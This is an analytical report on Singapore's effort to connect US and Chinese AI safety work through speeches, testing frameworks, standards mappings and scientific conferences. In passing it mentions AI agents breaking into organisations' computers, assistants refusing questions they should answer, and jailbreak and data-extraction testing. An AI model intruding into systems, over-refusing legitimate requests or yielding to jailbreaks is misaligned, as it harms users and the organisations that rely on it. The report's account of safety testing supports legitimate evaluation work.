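# Singapore's strategy of connecting the United States and China on AI safety

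## What Singapore's government says it can do

Singapore is a city-state of about 6 million people that keeps close ties with both the United States and China. Since late 2023, its government has tried to use that position in AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems reliable, under human control and away from people who would use them to do harm. It hosts scientific meetings on the subject, compares its testing rules with American and Chinese ones, and argues at the United Nations for shared international safeguards. Outside observers often call Singapore a bridge between the two countries.

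A third country could help because the United States and China see each other as rivals in AI. Their companies build nearly all of the most capable models, and the race is close. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, put the American lead at perhaps six months, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). With a gap that small, either government can read the other's call for caution as an attempt to get ahead. Yet a serious accident could hurt both countries, no matter whose model caused it. A country that neither regards as a rival could in principle bring their engineers together, or propose a common test, without raising the same suspicion.

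Singapore has its own reasons to volunteer as a link between the United States and China. Its digital policy fits what political scientists call hedging, in which a smaller state keeps useful ties with rival powers so that it need not depend on one of them or take its side. Josephine Teo is the Minister for Digital Development and Information and the government's most regular speaker on AI safety. In *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at Financial Times Future of AI Summit* (Teo, 2024), she described two parallel government dialogues. The one with Washington concerns "critical and emerging technologies" and includes AI safety. The one with Beijing concerns digital policy, and Singapore has used it to learn how Chinese officials think about regulating content that affects social harmony. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agency under Teo's ministry (MDDI), runs much of the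 country's AI governance work.

"Bridge" can mean at least three roles here. A host provides a meeting place, which requires a venue, some money and goodwill. A standards link makes the two sides' technical tests and rules comparable, so that a company or regulator working under one set can understand the other. In addition to what hosting requires, this needs technical staff and someone on each side willing to do the comparing. A mediator carries proposals between governments, which requires both governments to want a go-between, and Singapore cannot create that willingness on its own.

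### The official case

Ministers acknowledge Singapore's limits before describing what it can do. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, delivered to safety researchers a week before a general election, Teo (2025) said that citizens can choose their government but not the direction of AI. Singapore might not produce the most advanced chips or originate the most sophisticated models, she said, but it was "not without choices". She said it could prepare, and could contribute instead of commenting from the sidelines.

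A year later, Teo was blunter, telling the next gathering that Singapore "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI" and may never control the frontier of the technology (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). The government has set aside S$1 billion for a national AI research plan (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*), a substantial sum for a city but very little next to the budgets of the leading American labs.

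In the May 2026 speech, Teo also warned that countries may come to rely on systems "that they do not control and cannot fully inspect". When such a system fails or contributes to a major security incident, officials may know little about how it works or how access to it was decided. She named no country, and the concern applies to closed American and Chinese models alike, so Singapore's government, which buys from both countries, can raise it without singling out either.

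Teo argued that Singapore, though a small buyer, can attract companies by offering trust. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition", and said that companies choosing a site for a research centre will favour a place with stable, well-run oversight. The government was launching a scheme to accredit independent AI testers, so that a hospital or bank would know whose test results to believe. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in her ministry, has compared this with Singapore's rise as a financial centre. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports his view that finance came to Singapore because firms and investors from different parts of the world could operate there with confidence, not because of the size of its domestic market. This is the most commercial part of the case and probably the strongest, since it gives Singapore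 a reason to keep testing AI systems even if Washington and Beijing stop talking.

Teo also compared AI with civil aviation in a LinkedIn post in September 2026, while the heads of several American AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Thousands of standards cover how manufacturers build aircraft, how engineers service them and how airports and airspace operate, and neither passengers nor crew would board without those assurances. She wrote that AI will need "similar set-ups" in time and that no country can create them alone (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The analogy slightly overstates Singapore's leverage. A country can turn away an aircraft that fails its checks, however powerful the country that built it. Singapore has much less control over a model that runs on servers abroad and reaches people over the internet, though it can set conditions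 for the banks, hospitals and ministries that buy it.

Teo said in May that smaller countries may not shape AI individually, but together they can influence "international norms, standards and expectations". Singapore already has groups in which it can try this. More than thirty years ago it became the convener of the Forum of Small States at the United Nations, which still has about 108 members, as Teo noted in February 2026. Singapore has written an AI "playbook" for small states. It also chairs the working group on AI governance in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, which has a common guide on AI ethics.

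This last step has the least support. Teo doesn't explain in her speeches how shared expectations among a hundred governments, even if they adopt the same purchasing rules and vote the same way, would change what a lab in California or Hangzhou decides to train. Influence over how people *use* AI looks more plausible, and it fits her own list of what Singapore can offer, which covers trusted deployment, cybersecurity, public services and real-world testing in a dense city.

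### Staying on terms with both

At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, asked how Singapore manages in a world that some people see as "balkanised between China and the United States". Minister Josephine Teo replied that Singapore wants to remain a "trusted node", a place where others can send their most sophisticated technology because the risk of misuse is small (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*).

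In May, Teo mostly used "trust" to mean the confidence of people who use AI in Singapore. In February, she meant the confidence of foreign suppliers, which answer to the governments that control their exports. Suppliers' confidence is harder to keep, because a supplier on the American or Chinese side may trust Singapore less for dealing with the other.

Teo said Singapore could keep it by being "consistent and principled", and the principle she named was national interest. Singapore is consistently "pro-Singapore", so its choices sometimes match one country's wishes and sometimes another's. For example, the government treats the choice of 5G equipment as a commercial decision for mobile network operators, who must weigh performance, security and resilience within Singapore's rules. Setting rules without naming a preferred supplier is a clear example of hedging, though Teo did not use that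 word.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong described the same policy in November 2026, at the end of a four-day visit to China. He said Singapore wants to be "a place that is open", where firms can show and deploy technology from different countries (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). He accepted that some split may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas, but hoped for freedom of choice elsewhere. His example was self-driving cars: the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. This is a fair but easy example, because robotaxis are less contested than the advanced chips and frontier models that the two governments quarrel over most.

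For AI safety in particular, the most concrete statement came from Tan, on 24 September 2026, at a forum run by an organisation that promotes Singapore's ties with China. He did not ask countries to regulate AI in the same way. He wanted agreement on a few practical matters, which Lee set out in some detail:

- Countries need credible ways to evaluate what a model can do, and more consistency in what they measure, above all where a model could assist cyberattacks or biological research or act on its own.
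- They should agree on when extra safeguards apply, for instance once an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The safeguards could include limits on access and on the tools a model can reach, logging of its actions, and a way for operators to step in.
- They should report serious incidents and share what they learn, through channels that stay open "even when competition is intense".

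The first two items amount to a plan for building a standards link, because a shared threshold is of little use if the two sides measure different things. The third is closer to mediation, but Tan did not propose that Singapore run the channels, and there was no obvious need for it to do so. Three days earlier, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) had reported that American and Chinese officials were discussing directly with each other a system for notifying one another of dangerous AI incidents.

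### The proposal for a UN convention

Singapore took its most ambitious idea to the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026, when Balakrishnan said governments should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates bodies through which its members cooperate. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) explains the idea using the UN's climate convention as a model. Such treaties usually leave difficult targets and duties to later agreements, which makes them easier to sign but weaker at the start.

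Balakrishnan added that the world may also need a new institution, and named two existing ones as examples. The International Telecommunication Union manages global telecommunications and digital networks. The International Atomic Energy Agency oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology and has much more power, including the power to send inspectors. He singled out the milder function, setting common technical standards. He also called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. The whole proposal was tentative. At an Asia Society event the same week, he asked, "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" He did not say how a treaty body would enforce any of these measures.

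He rejected a pause more firmly. He told the Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. At the Asia Society, IANS reported, he said that he did not believe in halting AI development in the first place, though he called loss of control "a very real risk" and said that anyone who claims absolute control of the kill switch "is fooling you". He compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes and shared traffic rules as well as an engine.

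The choice of the UN follows from the argument about numbers. A year earlier, Balakrishnan had called the UN "the only game in town" because all 193 member states have a seat there, according to *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* (Baharudin, 2025). But the choice also moves Singapore somewhat away from the role of mediator, because in a negotiation among 193 governments it is one small state among many, with no special place between the United States and China.

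Other governments were moving in a similar direction. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework for AI in his own address. More than twenty countries and the European Union signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway in favour of binding government oversight of frontier models, and Singapore joined it. Two days before Balakrishnan spoke, Xi Jinping urged safeguards at a White House summit while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's theme was close to that of Wong, who had written that same week that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", as quoted in AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). A treaty built around that phrase would therefore initially be received well in Beijing and poorly in Washington, which would make it harder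 for Singapore to look equidistant from the two.

Balakrishnan's precedents are not very encouraging either. He cited the agreements on climate change and the law of the sea as difficult negotiations that were worth having. But the United States never ratified the law of the sea convention, and China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against it under that treaty.

A month later, Wong made a smaller proposal at an online leaders' meeting that Norway and Finland hosted on 28 October. He suggested an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, to share the lessons of a serious failure across countries and companies, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The pilot takes up the third item on Tan's list, and it has better prospects than the convention because it can begin with whoever is willing.

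### Who calls Singapore a bridge

The idea of Singapore as a link between Washington and Beijing owes much to outsiders. In a May 2025 headline, the American magazine WIRED described Singapore's vision for AI safety as bridging the US–China divide. In the article, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and prominent campaigner on AI risk, made what is still the clearest argument for Singapore as a convener. He argued that Singapore gets along with both East and West and knows that it will not build human-level AI itself. Because it will have to live with what others build, it has a strong interest in getting them to talk. Tegmark was himself involved in Singapore's efforts, as a member of the committee that planned the 2025 conference there. His argument explains Singapore's interest in the role better than it explains why the United States or China would accept Singapore in it.

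Interviewers have tended to frame Singapore's role in terms of the United States and China. At the Financial Times event in 2024, the host asked Teo whether good access to both countries was an opportunity. She listed the two dialogues, said it was "perhaps too narrow" to look only at those relationships, and turned to ASEAN and the Global South. When she spoke of a "bridge" herself in April 2025, she meant one from research to policy. The OECD's *Strengthening global AI safety* describes a connection between Southeast Asia and global forums. When Wong talked about building bridges in November 2026, he spoke of moving beyond the US–China rivalry and pointed to Singapore's ASEAN chairmanship in 2027.

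President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, who is head of state and not a minister, has used the most expansive language. The summary of his October 2026 lecture in Stockholm begins, "Bridge powers must step up to the plate." CNA's *'Bridge-builders' like Singapore, Sweden key amid risk of fragmented world order* (2026) reported his warning that without countries willing to do so, rivalry could push the world into competing blocs. But he was speaking about the international order in general, and in *Will the world ever get to a multipolar order?* (2026), he also argued that a stable order needs new rules between the United States and China themselves.

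Balakrishnan has probably come nearest to acting as a go-between, and he did it in public. In New York in September 2026, he spent an hour explaining to Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now runs the Asia Society, why China pursues AI so hard. He said that China missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation as a result, and does not intend to miss this one, though he added that he was "projecting into China's motivations". He also argued that both countries build on "essentially the same stack" of mathematics, techniques and machines, a more hopeful picture than Cuéllar's balkanised one. *What the West misses when it judges China’s dogged AI pursuit* (Garekar, 2026) recounts that Rudd pushed back on Chinese subsidies. Balakrishnan was interpreting China for an American audience. He carried no proposal from Beijing, and he said he was glad Trump and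 Xi were discussing AI directly.

In these speeches and interviews, ministers explicitly claim the role of host. Teo called hosting an honour and a privilege in May 2026. They claim the role of linking standards implicitly, by talking about "interoperable" rules and common evaluations. They neither offer to mediate between Washington and Beijing on AI nor rule it out, and they lose nothing by leaving this unclear.

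Sceptics accept part of the official case. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already "dangerously dependent", which is close to what Teo told her conference in May. He expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make their position worse, while she expects small states to gain some influence by working together. The disagreement over Singapore rests on three questions of fact. The first is whether its technical work connects with both powers or mainly with one of them and its allies. The second is whether its meetings change what governments do or only produce documents that scientists admire. The third is whether it can stay open to both sides once each has its own group for countries to join. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports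 that in September 2026 the government was still considering an invitation to the AI organisation that China has proposed, and that ASEAN had no common position on that body or on the rival American-led coalition.

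## Singapore's testing institutions and whom they connect

Any evidence that Singapore links American and Chinese technical standards should come from the bodies that write and run its tests. One of them is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), which the government launched in June 2022 to research privacy technology and how to judge whether AI systems are trustworthy. On 22 May 2024, IMDA designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and researches how to make it safe, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

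IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre through a S$50 million grant. The grant began in October 2022, before the centre took on its safety role, and also pays for work on data sharing and the training of 100 researchers. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas for the institute: methods of testing models, safe design and deployment, the risks of AI-generated content, and governance.

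Three bodies share the work. IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments, and the Digital Trust Centre does the technical work with IMDA's help, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, looks after the testing tools that companies use.

The Digital Trust Centre lists joint laboratories at NTU with Mastercard, an American company, and with Ant International, a Singapore-based payments firm that grew out of China's Ant Group. But the laboratories study cybersecurity and privacy, and neither is responsible for comparing American and Chinese safety tests.

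### How AI Verify works

AI Verify is Singapore's voluntary framework and software toolkit for testing AI systems against governance principles. IMDA and the country's data protection commission launched it in May 2022, released the code publicly a year later, and extended the framework to generative AI in May 2025. The 11 principles are transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and benefit to society and the environment. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* divides these into 106 checks, including 17 for safety and only one for explainability.

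Each check consists of an outcome the company should achieve, a process for achieving it, and the evidence that would prove the process exists. Under transparency, for instance, one outcome is that users know a system's purpose and limits. The process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The company marks each check "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

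The toolkit then runs three technical tests on the model itself, for fairness, explainability and robustness. These tests work on traditional models that sort cases into categories or predict a number. Generative AI needs separate tools, such as the foundation's Project Moonshot.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows the result for an invented company with a mock model that predicts whether loan applicants will default. Of the 85 process checks in that version, the company answered yes to 32, no to 29 and not applicable to 24. The summary page lists all three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished. In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the toolkit slightly altered the data. The fairness test found gaps of up to 0.04 between the genders in two error rates, and the company had to decide whether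 these were acceptable. The explainability test listed gender and race among the eight factors behind the model's predictions. The report advised the company to consider telling stakeholders about the factors, or to group them into less sensitive categories if disclosure would cause problems.

A bank's customer who read an AI Verify report would learn what the company had documented and how the model did on a few measures, but not whether the model was safe or lawful to use. This is deliberate, as AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit sets no ethical standards and so gives no pass or fail. This probably makes AI Verify easier to connect with foreign frameworks, since nobody has to accept Singapore's view of how much bias or error is too much.

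### From self-assessment to outside testers

Singapore Airlines was an early user of AI Verify, which it tried on Joey, a chatbot that answers staff questions about human resources. The technical tests did not support Joey's type of language model, so the airline relied on the process checks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*. The airline then changed its development process so that staff would test for particular principles at different stages.

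For a later system, a search assistant on its public website, the airline worked with IMDA and Resaro, a Singaporean testing firm. The assistant finds relevant documents in the airline's own databases, and a language model turns them into an answer. The main risk was a wrong or incomplete answer, for example about what documents a traveller needs. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the test:

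1. Resaro and the airline assembled 2,800 questions with reference answers. About two-thirds were wholly synthetic, and the rest were the airline's own test questions with changes such as misspellings and synonyms.
2. A language model broke each of the assistant's answers, and each reference answer, into separate factual claims.
3. A second model acting as judge measured precision (the share of the assistant's claims that the reference answer supported) and recall (the share of the reference claims that the assistant included).
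4. Resaro combined the two into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the correct answer is that a traveller needs a visa and a passport valid for six months. An assistant that mentions only the visa has perfect precision but a recall of one half, for an F1 score of about 0.67. Resaro then checked whether such failures came from the search step or the writing step, so the airline would know which to fix. It published the method for other testers to copy, but not the airline's scores. The airline had to choose its own threshold for going ahead.

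IMDA and the foundation tried this on a larger scale in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025. They brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test it. One firm tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential designs, and another measured how often Changi Airport's assistant refused questions it should have answered.

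Because a hospital and a bank worry about different errors, participants rarely found off-the-shelf benchmarks much help, except for checking public-facing applications for harmful content. Most had to create test data, often with AI's help. Language models were useful for judging the results, but humans had to calibrate them. These lessons are sensible, but they rest on the participants' accounts, because IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Participants worried mainly about inaccurate answers, breaches of industry rules and offensive content, rather than the dangerous capabilities that Tan Kiat How wants countries to measure in the same way.

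About half the participants were based in Singapore. The others came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the UK and the US, and none came from mainland China.

The pilot also contributed to the scheme to accredit outside testers. On 14 October 2026, the foundation announced the first five firms, all of which had taken part in the pilot: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists what the foundation examines, including technical skill, finances and a commitment to doing business in Singapore. This last criterion fits the ministers' argument that trust attracts investment. Accreditation lasts 12 months and does not certify that anything a firm has tested is safe. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that it covers particular kinds of testing and not every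 type of AI system.

On the same day, IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Several agents had broken into real organisations' computers that summer. The kit tests whether an agent finished the job, which tools it used, what information it reached and whether it respected its permissions. More than 20 companies advised on the kit, of which *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) names only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. The foundation also credits several American technology firms, but no Chinese ones, with helping to develop AI Verify itself.

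### The mapping to the American framework

Singapore's firmest technical link to Washington is a "crosswalk" between AI Verify and the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. IMDA and NIST published the crosswalk, a pair of tables, in October 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance that divides a company's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

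The table by NIST (2023) matches the American categories to AI Verify checks. Under Govern 2, for example, the people responsible for AI risks should have clear duties, authority and training. The matching AI Verify checks cover security, data governance, accountability and human oversight. A company that has gathered evidence for those checks in Singapore can therefore reuse it when an American client asks how it meets Govern 2, and only needs to fill the gaps.

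The match is inexact. One American category usually corresponds to several Singaporean checks. *Explaining the Crosswalk*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the technical tests have no counterpart because NIST's framework comes without a testing toolkit. A second, much more detailed table by NIST (2025) gives at least one AI Verify check for each of more than 200 actions that NIST suggests for generative AI. A single accountability check appears beside 19 actions. This reuse saves a lot of paperwork, but it also suggests that some of the matches are loose.

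Singapore's ministry announced in 2023 that the two frameworks were "interoperable", which overstates what the tables do. They compare procedures, both frameworks are voluntary, and a company that completes AI Verify earns no American certificate. Still, staff on both sides compared the frameworks item by item, which a standards link requires. They continued this work, and the second table appeared in May 2025, four months after a new American administration took office.

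The AI Verify Foundation's public announcements include both American mappings but none to a Chinese standard. The foundation has also mapped AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. This connects the two countries indirectly, because the American and Chinese national standards bodies both belong to ISO. But it does not help a company work out how an AI Verify report relates to China's rules for generative AI services.

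### The international network

Singapore's institute does much of its foreign work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

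In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American member, changing it from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included assessing rivals' AI systems and guarding against foreign rules that might burden American companies. NIST still houses it, so the working relationship with IMDA could continue, but its new duties make it a more awkward partner for Singapore, which wants Beijing to regard Singapore's tests as neutral.

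Within the network, Singapore has specialised in multilingual testing. Developers train and test their models mostly in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. As co-leader of the network's testing work, Singapore organised a joint exercise in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The testers examined whether safeguards held against requests involving violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and privacy, and against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reported in February 2025 that the exercise was meant to build members' skills and develop common methods.

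The institute has since tested agents in several languages with other members of the network. It has also worked separately with Japan on translating safety benchmarks, with Canada on studying whether AI judges score consistently across languages, and with South Korea on studying whether agents leak data during routine tasks. The project with South Korea is the closest to Tan's concern about systems that act on their own.

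Mandarin is one of Singapore's official languages, so testing in it does not necessarily indicate a link with China. The choice of models is better evidence of whether there is one. In November 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit testing organisation, gathered more than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four models. Claude and Llama were American, Aya came from a Canadian company, and SEA-LION came from Singapore. None of the four was Chinese, although Chinese models are widely used in Asia and one would have been an obvious addition.

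### What Singapore has agreed with each government

Singapore's formal agreements on AI follow the same pattern. Teo and Balakrishnan led the Singaporean side at the first US–Singapore Dialogue on Critical and Emerging Technologies, held in Washington in October 2023, and their American counterparts included Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023) lists three results: the first mapping, a joint AI Governance Group to exchange information, and more shared research on testing and certification.

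In June 2024 the United States and Singapore added a statement of shared principles. They planned for NIST and IMDA to map their generative AI frameworks to each other, which they did the following year, and for the two countries' safety institutes to work together on research. The relationship also has commercial interests behind it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* (2024), existing and promised AI investments by American companies in Singapore would total more than S$50 billion over the next few years.

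The British agreement came in November 2024 and deals only with AI safety. It commits the two countries' institutes to do joint research, work on international safety standards, exchange information, and jointly develop tests that cover an AI system from design to use. MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) says it also provides for frameworks on information sharing and intellectual property. These terms matter because testers often need access to things that a developer would rather keep private.

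Singapore has a Digital Policy Dialogue with China, which Teo described in 2024 as a way to learn how Chinese officials think about regulating content. That describes a conversation about policy, which has some value for a country trying to connect the United States and China, since nobody can compare two sets of rules without understanding the reasons for them. But it is an earlier stage than Singapore's work with Washington and London, in which technical staff have compared documents line by line or agreed to build tests together.

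The technical links therefore heavily favour the United States and its allies. Singapore can fairly answer that a test is useful to anyone who can run it, whoever helped to write it, and AI Verify's code is free to download in both China and the United States. Singapore was also the only Southeast Asian founder of the network, and its institute runs workshops for neighbouring countries that are not members.

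Singapore's most promising step in this direction is a proposal for a new international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on how to benchmark generative AI and probe it for weaknesses. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the proposal builds on AI Verify and IMDA's starter kit and is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. If ISO's members adopt it, American and Chinese developers could test their models in the same way without either government endorsing the other's framework.

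Singapore's tests suit countries outside the network, which mostly need reliable tests that they can afford. They are less useful for connecting the United States and China. A Chinese company can run the tests today, but its regulator has no obligation to accept the results, and an American buyer would still not know how the results relate to Chinese requirements. Solving this would require a Chinese agency willing to work with IMDA to compare their two sets of rules, as NIST did.

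## The Singapore conferences and the direct US–China talks

Chinese scientists attend Singapore's conferences, although no Chinese agency has compared its rules with Singapore's as NIST has. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there for the Singapore Conference on AI, subtitled an "International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety". Many researchers were already in the city that week for ICLR, one of the field's largest annual conferences. Eight academics planned the exchange. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin were from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong was from NTU in Singapore. The other five worked in North America: Yoshua Bengio, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark. Tegmark had publicly argued for Singapore as a convener.

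The meeting produced a research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). The planners wrote a draft before it, based mainly on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. They also drew on lists of research priorities from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from government bodies, including NIST and the British AI safety institute. They sent the draft to every participant, discussed it at the meeting and revised it over several rounds of comments, keeping to points most people agreed on.

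The "consensus" is therefore fairly modest. The contributors took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. The planners also excluded AI policy from the start, which made agreement much easier because a scientist at a Chinese state institute could support research on monitoring AI systems without taking a position on American export controls.

The agenda has three areas. Risk assessment covers ways of measuring what a system can do and how much harm it might cause, including secure facilities where outside auditors could examine a model without being able to steal it. Development follows ordinary safety engineering, in which engineers specify how a system should behave, design it to behave that way and verify that it does. Control covers monitoring a system after release and stepping in if it goes wrong.

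### Why rivals might share safety research

*The Singapore Consensus* mainly argues that competitors have "areas of mutual interest", where sharing does them little harm and an accident would hurt them all. It compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards.

Their first example from AI is the risk threshold, a level of danger at which a developer has to act. For instance, a developer might decide not to release a model that could substantially help people plan cyberattacks. If an American lab publishes that threshold and explains how it measures whether a model has reached it, a Chinese lab can tell when its own model needs better safeguards, while learning very little about how to train a stronger one. The American lab gains too, because criminals could use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital.

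The argument is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers need difficult attack exercises and techniques for getting the model's best performance, and both could help a rival improve its own model. The 2026 version of the Consensus therefore makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

The aircraft comparison also leaves out a reason Boeing and Airbus cooperate. Both need approval from the same American and European regulators to sell their aircraft around the world, so they have to meet similar standards anyway. No regulator has that kind of power over both OpenAI and Alibaba. The contributors make a good case that sharing would demand little of companies, but that alone won't make them do it.

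### The 2026 revision

Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026 and published a revised Consensus in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The revised Consensus lists societal resilience, previously a topic within the control area, as a fourth area. This area covers preparations for the failures and misuse that developers do not prevent.

The contributors made this change because misuse was growing and prevention had gaps. They estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A user can strip the safeguards from such a model, and its developer cannot recall it. Resilience research therefore covers defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or patching vulnerable software faster.

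A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. "Least privilege", for example, means that an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, and "interruptibility" means that a person can stop it while it is working. The report describes the rules and guidance on each principle in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. This comparison is closer to a standards link with China than anything in AI Verify. A company could use it to see where American and Chinese expectations for agents overlap.

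### Who took part

The 2025 list of contributors included people from American companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chinese contributors came mostly from universities and research institutes, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and none came from a large Chinese AI company. The 2026 list has contributors from the same five American companies and from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The inclusion of a Huawei employee is striking because the company has been under American trade restrictions since 2019.

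Chinese organisations also had more say over the text. They supplied two of the eight planners in 2025 and five of the 14 members of the steering committee in 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, provided one of the three lead writers and helped IMDA run the secretariat.

Some of these people are close to the Chinese government. Two contributors work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry that helps write China's technical standards. Xue has led a government committee of experts on AI governance. Ideas from Singapore could plausibly reach Chinese officials through them.

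By contrast, neither list includes anyone from the US federal government. The only American public official on the 2025 list worked for New York City's technology office, and the 2026 list has none. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on its risk framework, contributed in 2026, but by then she had moved to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU all had people from their official AI bodies on both lists.

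Singapore's conferences therefore have the opposite gap to its testing work. People from Chinese state institutes help write the text, but American officials are absent. American companies can pass on what they learn, and some have good access to the White House, but they have their own interests and cannot make promises on the government's behalf.

### What followed from the conferences

The revised Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus and not a policy document. It comes with a note that sorts the research by policy problem, from cyberattacks to child safety. The contributors hope that the Consensus will guide research funding, but others make the policy and funding decisions.

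The closest policy parallels to the Consensus are in Singapore itself. IMDA's October 2026 starter kit tests whether agents respect their permissions, which is close to the principle of least privilege. Three of the first five accredited testing firms, AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, had people among the 2026 contributors. But IMDA helped to organise the conference and runs the testing programme, so the similarities may simply reflect what its staff were already working on. They are therefore weak evidence that the Consensus changed a policy, even in Singapore.

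The contributors write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that new methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and someone holds developers accountable. A scientific conference can improve the methods, but stronger incentives usually require governments to act, so the absence of American officials matters more than it would at an ordinary research meeting.

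### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them the previous November. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's access to technology. The two governments issued separate accounts, announced no joint project and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

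The Geneva talks achieved little, partly because Washington wanted to discuss risks without discussing its chip controls, which Beijing saw as a large part of the problem. The two sides also hadn't agreed on a technical task for officials to continue afterward. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that was a promise between leaders about one extreme case.

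AI returned to the leaders' agenda in 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September, and the meetings produced several trade deals and an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

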